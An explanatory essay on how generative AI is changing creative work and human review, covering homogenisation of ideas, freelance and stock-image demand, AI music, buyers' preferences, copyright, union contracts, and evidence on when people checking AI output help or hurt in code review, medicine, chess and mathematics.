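Homogenisation means that works by different makers become more alike. *Generative AI and Creativity*, a 2025 review of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, found that the ideas of people who used AI were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse than those of people who did not. This is a large effect, but a customer or reader who sees only one of the ideas would never notice it.

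The effect persists in newer models. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine AI models the earlier work behind each of 11,683 published scientific papers, then compared the models' ideas with what the human authors had done. Only 12% of the human papers mainly aimed to connect separate lines of research, compared with between 47% and 64% of the AI ideas. Individually, the AI ideas were not obviously worse. Those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified a specific obstacle about as precisely as the human papers did and contained slightly less boilerplate.

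Part of the difference may come from the instructions to look for gaps across the given papers, which encourage ideas that connect those papers. But models given the same instructions varied considerably in how often they proposed such ideas, and all nine were far from the human pattern.

*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) divides variety into three parts: the number of kinds in a collection, how evenly the items are spread among them, and how different the kinds are. The research ideas were spread unevenly, with too many of one kind, and the AI stories weren't different enough from one another.

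A firm can discard its weaker ideas, so usually only the best one matters. The best one gets better with more ideas, a higher average quality and a wider spread in quality. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 ideas from business students with 200 from GPT-4 for products aimed at college students and costing no more than $50. Potential customers were more interested in buying the AI's products, and 35 of the 40 most popular ideas came from the AI, even though its ideas were much more alike.

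Similarity among AI ideas could still matter when many firms use the same AI. Suppose a firm's staff think of 100 different products, each with a 1% chance of becoming a hit. An AI also suggests 100, but only 30 are really different because the rest are near-copies. Each of the 30 has a 7% chance of becoming a hit. That sevenfold advantage is roughly what the AI had among the most popular ideas in the experiment.

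| | Different ideas | Chance that each is a hit | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, ideas from staff | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| One firm, ideas from AI | 30 | 7% | 2.1 |
| Ten firms, ideas from staff | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Ten firms, same ideas from AI | 30 | 7% | 2.1 |

A single firm does better by using the AI. But if ten firms use it and all get the same 30 ideas, together they find no more hits than one firm would, and they end up selling the same products. The example is exaggerated, because staff at different firms often have the same idea and AI does not give everyone identical answers. Still, a choice that makes sense for each firm can leave customers with fewer good products.

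The same applies to a culture. Readers who compared two stories at a time might choose the AI one every time and end up with many similar books about grieving researchers and their conscious machines. Later writers would also have less variety to draw on. Terwiesch and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had seen varied examples then had more novel ideas. In science, if half of all new projects in a field connected existing lines of research, fewer people would probably be checking assumptions or building instruments.

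Not all variety is worth having, though. The further a student's product idea was from the nearest AI idea, the less customers wanted to buy it. Some ideas are unusual because other people have considered them and seen that they wouldn't work.

### Can better prompts supply the variety?

If AI could produce varied work with the right instructions, homogenisation would be a weak reason to keep employing people. Terwiesch and colleagues tried several remedies for homogenisation on the same product task, mostly with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They scored diversity much as in the story experiment, but with different software, so the two sets of scores can't be compared.

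| Source of the product ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o with the ordinary prompt | 0.679 |
| GPT-4 with the ordinary prompt | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o making its ideas "bolder" | 0.575 |
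| GPT-4o, one idea per separate session | 0.452 |

When the researchers pooled models from four companies, they could not distinguish the resulting diversity from the students'. Random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, did almost as well. They did slightly better than having students choose the problems, which is the closest equivalent here to the human planner in the story chains, so at least in this task, invented people could replace real ones.

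Other remedies backfired. When asked for bolder ideas, GPT-4o kept repeating the same few features, especially scents. More eccentric personas, including Martians, produced ideas that were less like the human ones but still similar to each other. Asking for one idea per session gave the worst result, because the model had no access to its earlier suggestions. Thousands of people asking the same chatbot the same question are also using separate sessions, so this result may be the best guide to AI's effect on a whole market or culture. It may also help explain why the AI story chains, each of which started afresh, were so alike.

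Producing more ideas also helps. As Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number of GPT-4o's ideas from 100 to 1,000, the typical student idea had an increasingly close AI match, and the matches were still improving at 1,000. The most unusual student ideas remained hard to match. A person or program would also have to choose among the 1,000 ideas, and the research-idea experiment gives little reason to trust experts to choose well.

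Personas have been less successful elsewhere. In the story chains, they closed only part of the gap between AI and people. Hu and colleagues found that personas made GPT-4.1's ideas more useful but less novel, and left overall creativity about the same. Products for students may be easier to vary than story plots, because a different customer suggests a different need. Diversity scores based on similarity of meaning can also be misleading. In the story experiment, the AI's paraphrasing slightly raised the diversity score while the plots stayed the same.

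The technical case for needing people to supply variety is weak for product ideas and somewhat stronger for fiction, though the fiction evidence comes from an old model. It is also unclear whether anyone will use the remedies. A firm that wants to stand out from its competitors has a reason to pool models or write unusual prompts, but a student who wants one good story has no reason to care that thousands of others are getting a similar one. The company that runs the chatbot could vary its answers between users, but might hesitate if that meant giving some of them a worse story.

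Even if human planners are hard to replace, there may be few jobs for them. An all-human story chain needed six people, while a chain with a human planner needed only that planner, who had at most 20 minutes. Unless readers wanted six times as many stories, or would pay more for stories a person helped create, most of the writers would have no work.

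## Do buyers and audiences still pay for human creative work?

Clients are commissioning less of the everyday writing and illustration that AI does well. Most people say they would pay more for human work, but in two experiments with real money they didn't. Demand looks safest for work by particular people whom buyers already know, but it may support few jobs.

### Freelance writing and illustration

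Freelance marketplaces show changes in demand early, because a client who starts using a chatbot can stop posting jobs. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises several studies of the first years of generative AI. In one, posts for writing and coding jobs that AI could automate fell by 21% compared with posts for more manual work, and posts for image creation fell by 17%. In another, the declines were sharpest for short jobs.

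The decline has continued. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) gives each type of work's share of job posts on Upwork. The 2025 figures below are calculated from the changes in the paper.

| Type of work | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.51% | 0.41% | −20% |
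| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

These are shares of a shrinking total, so graphic design could have kept its share and still lost jobs. Between early 2023 and early 2025, content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. Some of the growth in video comes from clients who want a freelancer to operate AI video tools.

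Content writing made up 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations in the study by OpenAI and Upwork, so many people who used to hire writers are probably drafting their own blog posts and product descriptions. Of 63 types of work, 43 fit this explanation because they either lost share and were relatively common in ChatGPT, or gained share and were relatively rare there. The other 20 didn't fit, so AI can't be the only cause. Both companies have little reason to exaggerate the fall in writing work.

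Being good at the work has not protected freelancers much. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which experienced, top-rated freelancers lost at least as much in contracts and earnings as others did. A high rating assures clients that the work will be competent, but that assurance is less valuable when a chatbot can also do competent work.

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) is based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Of the 11 who worked in design and media, ten used AI and seven said it was replacing human work. One designer, Mostafizur Rahman, said that a logo used to take three to five days and now takes AI 15 minutes at most.

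Artists' overall incomes changed much less, at least at first. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* compares American artistic occupations with more and less exposure to language models, and finds little sign of lower earnings through 2023. Many artists have salaried jobs, which change more slowly than one-off commissions, and the image and video tools of 2023 were far weaker than today's.

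### Stock images and fan art

A stock-image marketplace, where businesses and journalists subscribe to download pictures, provides better evidence of cause and effect. In December 2022 it announced that it would accept AI images, and six months later it let them in, with labels. For legal reasons, it kept them out of categories involving brand names. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) uses this exclusion to compare the categories that opened to AI with branded ones that stayed closed.

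The table shows how the open categories changed relative to the closed ones after AI images arrived. The percentages are converted from the study's logarithmic estimates, so some are higher than the figures in its introduction.

| | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images per month | +119% | −20% |
| Contributors active per month | +89% | −22% |
| Images sold | +48% | −32% |

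Buyers knew which images were made with AI and paid the same price for either kind, so AI images did not sell because they were cheaper. AI images also made the selection more varied, unlike the AI stories and product ideas in the experiments on homogenisation. Some contributors who stopped making images without AI may have started using it instead of leaving. The comparison would also overstate the losses if artists moved from the open categories to the branded ones.

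Work made without AI held up better in categories that mostly show people. Anyone recognisable in a picture has to sign a release before the marketplace can sell it, and Goldberg and Lam think this may have helped photographers. Small, specialised categories went almost entirely to AI.

Illustrators have lost attention as well as sales. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime-style art, in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* In October 2022, the AI writing service NovelAI added an image generator that was unusually good at this style. Within weeks, AI accounted for about 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of comics, because the generator could not keep a character looking the same from panel to panel.

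Illustrators who did not use AI then posted 10.1% less than expected, based on how much comic artists posted. The drop was 14.3% among those who linked to pages where they sold their work. Each illustration also got fewer bookmarks, which matter because illustrators turn followers into paying subscribers. Those who drew characters from the franchises with the most AI posts, such as Pokémon, cut back the most, and some also began drawing characters from other franchises. Newer generators are much better at keeping characters consistent, so comic artists may no longer be protected.

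### AI music: many uploads, few listeners

In early 2025 the streaming service Deezer received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. By April 2026 the number was 75,000, or 44% of all uploads, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). By October it was nearly 90,000, and these tracks made up more than half of uploads on peak days. Yet they account for only 1–3% of listening, according to Deezer's announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

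Even that figure overstates how much AI music people choose to hear. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically from bots that play a track repeatedly to collect royalties. If the same were true now, real people playing AI tracks would account for as little as 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

This comparison is unfair to AI in two ways, so it may overstate listeners' preference for human music. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and playlists, so listeners rarely come across them. The uploads are also all new, whereas listening is spread over decades of recordings. Most new songs by unknown human musicians get very few plays too. Spotify has been less strict, and AI bands there have drawn millions of streams without telling listeners how they made the music.

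People also hear more AI music than they realise. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) describes a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, in which 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. But of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% brought at least one such track with them, perhaps without knowing it. One track in a large collection doesn't amount to much listening, and Deezer sells AI-detection technology, so it benefits from concern about AI music.

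### Will people pay more because a person made it?

People could remain necessary even if AI's work were better, because buyers may care who made a work, copyright law requires a human author, and some contracts reserve roles for people.

There is good evidence that people care who made a work when they are asked for an opinion. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful, novel and meaningful when the label credited AI. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but they didn't have to spend any money to say so.

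In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) tested whether people act on the preference. They gave 654 Americans a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half the participants believed Brown had written it, and the others knew it was by AI. The story stopped halfway through, and participants said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending. The experimenters held them to their answers.

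Participants who knew the story was by AI rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, and found it especially lacking in authenticity. But they offered almost the same amounts of money (about 18 cents) and work for the ending. More than a third of participants said they would pay more for human writing, yet even in this group the label made no significant difference to their offers.

Participants were already halfway through the story when they had to decide, and they wanted to know what happened. The label might have mattered more if they had been choosing which story to start.

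In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran a larger test with 1,025 people and more than 1,600 simple computer games. Some participants designed games by instructing an AI coding agent. Other games came from an AI that wrote its own instructions. Buyers then said how much they would pay to play a game, rather than a plain version of it, for at least a minute.

Buyers who did not know who had designed the games offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's than for the humans'. Buyers who did know offered 6.0 cents more, which is statistically the same. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either. Before seeing the AI's idea, the 180 creative professionals among the designers had expected to beat it by 17 cents.

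The label in this experiment was weak, because even the human games came from a person "who worked with an AI." Both experiments also involved strangers' work that people bought in private and used for a few minutes. Someone who buys a painting may want to meet the painter, hang the picture where guests will see it and own something that nobody else has. We can learn little about such buyers from these results, though they are bad news for people who write product descriptions or design casual games.

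The bias in people's opinions could also be smaller outside experiments. The researcher de Rooij combined the results of many studies of visual art. In PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep*, he says the bias seemed particularly strong in online studies. He plans to repeat the tests in galleries and museums.

### When audiences can't tell the difference

A preference for human work can help human makers only if buyers know which work is human. In the game experiment, buyers who saw no labels could not tell. They put the chance that a person had designed a game at 58% for the human-made games and 59% for the AI-made ones.

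Some people credit humans with AI's work. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten judged whether people or AI had made each of 50 pictures. The typical reader was right 60% of the time. Readers were 22 percentage points more likely to think a person had made a picture if it was their favourite. This was equally true of AI and human pictures.

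Even among the readers who most disliked AI art, 47% of favourite pictures were made by AI, and many of these readers believed a person had made the picture they chose. They may have liked the picture because they thought a person made it, or assumed a person made it because they liked it. In either case, unlabelled AI work can benefit from people's preference for human work.

Suspicion of AI use can also hurt human makers. Because any book on Amazon might be by AI, a reader may distrust even an author who wrote every word. Makridis (2026), in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, argues that credible proof of origin therefore has economic value. Deezer's detection tool is one attempt to provide such proof, and the service plans to let users hide all fully AI-generated music.

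Labels are less useful for the growing amount of work that people make with AI's help, because a simple label doesn't show how much of the work AI did. In Deezer's survey, 45% of people thought it acceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master a track, but 54% thought it unacceptable to use AI to create a whole track with little human involvement.

### Copyright requires a human author

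In the United States, only a person can be the author of a copyrighted work. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system as its sole author, and the Copyright Office refused. In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The court reasoned that the law's provisions are written for human authors. For example, the length of a copyright depends on when the author dies. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

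Thaler did not claim to have made the picture himself, so the court did not have to decide how much a person must contribute. The Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone are not enough with current technology, because the user does not control how the system turns them into a work. It had already refused to register a prize-winning image by Jason Allen, who said he had revised his prompt at least 624 times. But a person can copyright the parts they write or draw themselves, their changes to an AI image, and a creative arrangement of AI material.

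This gives a film studio a good reason to involve people, since anyone could copy a character that nobody owns. The studio has much less reason to employ many of them, because one artist who substantially redraws an AI character may create something it can protect, in far less time than designing the character from scratch would take. A shop that needs a picture for this week's newsletter probably doesn't care whether someone copies it.

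### Contracts that reserve work for people

Film and television unions have gone further than copyright law. After a 148-day strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract under which AI cannot receive a writing credit and studios cannot make writers use it. A studio that gives a writer AI-generated text to revise must say so, and it cannot use the text as grounds for paying the writer less.

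The rule that most directly protects jobs does not mention AI. It generally requires a studio to employ at least five writers once it has approved a series of 7 to 12 episodes, unless one person writes the whole series. Even if AI made each writer twice as fast, the studio would still have to hire five. Their work could then become the removable kind of bottleneck, which a contract keeps in place whether or not the work improves the script.

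The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, took a different approach in its 2023 contract. A studio needs an actor's consent to make a digital replica of them, and generally has to pay to use it. The contract does not ban wholly artificial performers, but it requires studios to notify the union and bargain over them.

The writers' contract was due to expire in May 2026 and the actors' in June, and the unions have to defend these terms in every negotiation. Their power to do so depends on studios needing their members, and better AI could reduce that need. The contracts also bind only the companies that sign them, so they don't help an illustrator on Pixiv or a copywriter on Upwork. If audiences move from television to AI videos online, their money goes to producers the contracts don't cover.

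### When attention is the scarce input

If an average track lasts three minutes, the AI music that Deezer receives in one day would take more than six months to play nonstop. The economist Herbert Simon pointed out in 1971 that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so more information makes attention scarcer. The same happens when songs and pictures can be produced cheaply. Audiences have no more time than before, so making another one adds almost nothing to what they consume, and the difficult part is getting someone to notice it.

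In July 2026, Deezer began deleting AI tracks that nobody had played for six months, according to PCWPlus' Hungarian report *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. Unheard tracks clutter search results, even though storing them costs little.

Musicians compete directly for attention because of how streaming services pay them. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that Spotify, Apple Music and several others divide royalties according to each artist's share of total streams. If a service had $1 million to distribute and AI tracks got 3% of streams, they would receive $30,000 that would otherwise go to human musicians. If 85% of those AI streams were fraudulent and the service refused to pay for them, human musicians would lose only $4,500. At today's level of listening, AI uploads do little direct harm to musicians' royalties, but they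 could do much more harm if services began recommending AI tracks.

Companies that direct attention are therefore well placed to gain. The stock-image marketplace sold more pictures after it admitted AI-generated images, although any given image was less likely to sell. On average, about a third of new images sold within the month, and AI reduced that share by about five percentage points. Pixiv could also earn more from extra visitors and advertising even if human illustrators lost followers.

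### Known artists and ordinary commissions

Artists who already have an audience should gain too, because a familiar name saves people from searching through thousands of unfamiliar ones. Taylor Swift's Eras Tour, which ended in December 2024, sold more than 10 million tickets for about $2 billion. Fans could already stream the songs for almost nothing, so they were paying for something that a perfect copy of the music didn't give them.

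The tour took place before AI music flooded streaming services, and Swift is not a typical musician. But the appeal of seeing a particular person is unlikely to depend on whether a machine can write a better song. Acclaim alone is not enough, though, and the buyer probably has to care about the artist already. Participants in the story experiment read a short biography of Jason Brown, but his name did not make them pay more.

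A famous artist can also draw paying audiences without doing much work. Since 2022, millions of people have bought tickets to *ABBA Voyage* in London, where digital versions of the band's four members perform, looking as they did in the 1970s. The show employs live musicians, but the stars don't have to be there. SAG-AFTRA's rules on replicas would let a well-known actor earn money in a similar way, and each role a replica plays is one a less famous actor doesn't get.

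Something similar happened when cinemas adopted recorded sound in the late 1920s. Famous performers reached far larger audiences, while thousands of American musicians who had accompanied silent films lost their jobs. Demand for star writers and artists can therefore last while demand for product descriptions and simple illustrations falls, and the stars' earnings don't show how many people can make a living from creative work.

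The two markets are connected because few artists start out famous. Small commissions have let young writers and illustrators support themselves while they improved and found an audience. If those commissions go to AI, a larger share of the artists who become known may be people who could afford to work unpaid for years.

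## When does a person in the loop slow the work or make it worse?

A person is "in the loop" when an AI's work can't take effect until that person approves or changes it. If buyers don't mind who did the work, keeping someone in the loop makes sense only when the improvement they make outweighs the delay. In several experiments, people made a strong AI's work worse.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers short tasks from their own professions. Some worked alone, and the others could use one of 13 AI models. Experienced professionals graded the work out of 7. For tasks that involved only analysis and writing, Merali also collected answers from the models alone.

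| Who did the work | Average grade |
|---|---|
| People alone | 3.5 |
| Weak models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| People with weak models | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | 5 to 6 |
| People with the strongest models | about 4.3 |

People improved the weak models' answers but made the strong models' answers worse. They had an incentive to submit the better answer, because a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay. Merali thinks they brought the answers closer to their own level, which fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found in earlier experiments. They may also have given the models worse instructions than the researcher did, in which case the answers were already worse before anyone checked them. The tasks took an hour at most, so the result may not hold for long projects.

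### A model in which people check too little

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, starts from the opposite worry, that AI will produce far more work than experts can check.

The model lines up all tasks from the easiest for AI (*i* = 0) to the hardest (*i* = 1). The cost of automating task *i* is

c_A(i) = i / K

where *K* combines compute with the knowledge AI can draw on. The cost of having a person verify the result is

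c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S

where *w* is the expert's pay, *S* is the expert's experience, and *t(i)* is how long a mistake takes to come to light. Some coding errors show up in milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. An expert who approves the investment is responsible for it all that time, so verification can be expensive even if reading the proposal takes an hour.

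Firms automate a task when the cost of automating it, c_A, is less than *w*. They can afford to check it when the cost of verifying it, c_H, is below a budget *B*, which depends on how much they stand to lose from a mistake. Doubling *K* halves c_A for every task but leaves c_H unchanged. As *K* grows, more tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and competition pushes firms to automate them anyway.

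The resulting harm is

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

where *L* is the amount of work AI does, *s* is the share people can check, and τ measures how well the AI's work matches what people wanted. Suppose AI does 1,000 pieces of work, people can check 600, and τ is 0.9. Then 40 bad pieces get through. If AI's output grows tenfold and people can still check only 600, 940 get through, more than 23 times as many.

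This prediction depends on human checking staying slow. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a summary for the public, describes checking time as fixed by biology. But the model's equation allows checking time to fall, since better tests and monitoring can reveal mistakes sooner. Catalini and his co-authors urge firms to invest in both.

The prediction also depends on AI being bad at checking AI, because otherwise verification would get cheaper along with everything else AI does. The model assumes that an AI checker shares many of the maker's blind spots. If two systems each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same errors, 10% still get through, and the second check only makes people more confident.

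In the equations, AI checking multiplies the rate at which AI drifts from human intentions by a penalty κ. In the long run,

τ = T / (T + κηG)

where *T* is the time experts spend on oversight, *G* is the gap between what AI can do and what people can verify, and η is how strongly that gap causes drift. With *T* = 0.5 and η*G* = 0.1, τ settles at 0.83 if κ is 1 but at 0.33 if κ is 10. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* assumes that κ is much greater than 1 and offers no estimate of it. If developers can build AI checkers whose mistakes are mostly independent of the maker's, κ would be close to 1 and the shortage of human checkers would matter much less.

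### Software developers can't keep up with reviews

Before a change to a program takes effect, another developer usually reads and approves it. In June 2025 a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of its developers. The company reached its target after ten months. By then the total number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

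| Share of changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| A person reviewed and commented | about 39% | about 21% |

Review slowed the work. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go through after a person first looked at them than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The company kept up by letting more changes through without a human review, and in many of the remaining reviews, the reviewer approved the change without comment.

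The share of changes that developers later had to undo fell slightly, even though the model would predict more bad work. Some of the human reviews had probably been preventing very few problems. However, developers undo a change only when someone notices a problem, so this measure misses code that works today but will be hard to maintain in two years.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a July and August survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56% of them and easier for 22%. In addition, 47% said they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, and 49% said they more often dealt with code authors who couldn't explain their own changes.

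Most respondents thought AI had made their reviews better and faster, yet those who used it found it no easier to keep up. The busiest reviewers may be the most likely to use AI, which would hide some of its benefit. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the typical wait for an AI review on the code-sharing site GitHub is between one and five minutes, so the delay does not come from getting an AI to start.

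Other measurements differ on how long the delay is, and on whether there is one. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from the software company Faros AI, in which teams that used AI heavily in 2025 completed 98% more changes but spent 91% longer on review. But in public GitHub projects, changes by AI agents go through faster than changes by people. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that people and tools also review the agents' changes less often, which may explain the difference in speed.

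The best-known evidence that AI slows developers down is out of date. In a trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time by 18% for developers from the original trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, but they probably understate the time saved, because many developers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

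More recent estimates are higher but rest on weaker methods. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, although METR's own staff, who know how unreliable such guesses are, gave lower figures. According to an estimate by He and colleagues, each developer's own use of AI led to about 1.5 times as many changes. At Anthropic, people completed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output there. His inference assumes the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree.

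Meta has tried to save reviewers' time by sorting code changes by risk. One program predicts how likely each change is to cause an incident, an AI reads the code, and automated tests run. If the predicted risk is low and the AI is confident that it sees no problem, the change takes effect without waiting for human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that more than 331,000 changes have taken this route. Developers undid these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused a fiftieth as many incidents. The figures show that a company can identify many changes for which human review would have prevented very little. Meta had picked these changes for being safe, so their better record isn't evidence that AI reviews code better than people do.

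### Doctors who overrule a better diagnosis

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written descriptions of patients. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, hardly better than the 74% of doctors with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. But the researchers had written GPT-4's instructions carefully, and the doctors had no training in using it. In a later trial on how to treat patients, GPT-4 did improve doctors' scores, and doctors using it did about as well as GPT-4 alone.

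Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) studied radiologists reading chest X-rays with an AI that was more accurate than most of them. Seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, partly because they gave too much weight to their own judgement. The researchers concluded that hospitals should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist, and rarely to both.

Simple arithmetic explains why good doctors can make a good AI worse. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. A doctor who sometimes overrules it will correct some wrong answers and spoil some right ones. The doctor helps only if

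chance of correcting a wrong answer / chance of spoiling a right one > a / (1 − a)

A doctor who reviews the answers of an AI that is right half the time improves accuracy if the doctor is more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the doctor has to be more than 99 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

Recent evidence suggests that a person checking an AI's work can already find it hard to avoid making it worse. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI had its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians diagnose simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right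 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. To avoid lowering the AI's accuracy on the hard cases, a physician checking its answers would need to be about five times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to spoil a right one. In practice, though, a generalist would refer many of those patients to a specialist, and a real patient may show signs that nobody entered into the system.

Dividing up the cases can work better than having people second-guess every answer. In a Swedish breast-cancer screening trial with about 106,000 women, AI sorted the scans so that most went to one radiologist and the riskiest went to two. Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that this detected 29% more cancers than having two radiologists read every scan, with 44% less reading.

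Utah is testing a way to gradually take doctors out of the loop. In a pilot that began in October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews prescriptions after the AI has issued them, and after that checks a weekly sample.

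In the later stages, patients no longer wait for the physician's review, but the physician can no longer stop a bad prescription before it is issued. That is reasonable for acne, because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and a poor choice is usually easy to reverse. For a dangerous drug, the physician would be reviewing too few patients to show that the AI is safe enough. If the physician finds no serious mistakes in 100 patients, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 patients it could still be as high as 0.6%.

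### How long human partners helped chess computers

AI overtook people in chess long before it did in medicine. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer, and tournaments for teams of people and computers followed. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov attributed their success to how well they chose positions for the computers to examine and compared the answers.

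Human help probably stopped improving chess computers' play in the second half of the 2010s, though nobody ran a careful experiment to find out when. By one widely repeated count, teams of people and computers won 53 games in a 2014 tournament and computers alone won 42, but the count doesn't adjust for how many of each took part. In December 2017 DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess, had played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, without losing any.

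The best chess programs are rated roughly 800 points above the strongest human, a gap at which the weaker player can expect to score about 1%. The comparison is rough because programs earn their ratings against one another, but it leaves little doubt that when a person and a program disagree over a move, the person is usually wrong. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use computers, nearly all top games end in draws, so the results show little sign of any human contribution.

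Human partners therefore remained useful for perhaps twenty years after a computer first beat the world champion. That period could be shorter for programmers and doctors, because AI is now improving faster than chess programs did. It could also be longer, because an AI programmer or doctor may lack facts that a person knows, whereas a chess program is given the whole position.

### Mathematics: checking proofs and judging ideas

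The case for leaving people out is strongest for mathematical proofs, because a computer can check them. A proof checker such as Lean checks each step of an argument and rejects the argument if any step doesn't follow. It is an ordinary program, so it doesn't share an AI's blind spots. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* lists mathematical proofs among the areas where verification is easy.

In October 2026 an internal Claude model found a way to solve the logic problem 3-SAT in less than exponential time, which many researchers had believed was impossible. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that the model found the core algorithm with no human input. OpenAI's AI had reached the same result separately, with a proof checked in Lean. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so people contributed mainly after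 the discovery.

A mathematician was involved from an earlier stage when Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which concerns the statistics of objects in number theory. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (December 2026) reports that Carlo Pagano guided the team of AI agents. Nobody has reported running the same problem with and without a guide, so it is unclear whether Pagano saved the agents months of searching or whether they could have managed without him.

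Lean can't be used to judge whether a theorem is important or to explain it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is already short of people who can do this. It used to receive about 800 submissions, but its public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may now submit at most five papers, all public and under their own names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The rules limit how much of the reviewers' attention each author can take up and require authors to show that they understand their results, which takes more human time.

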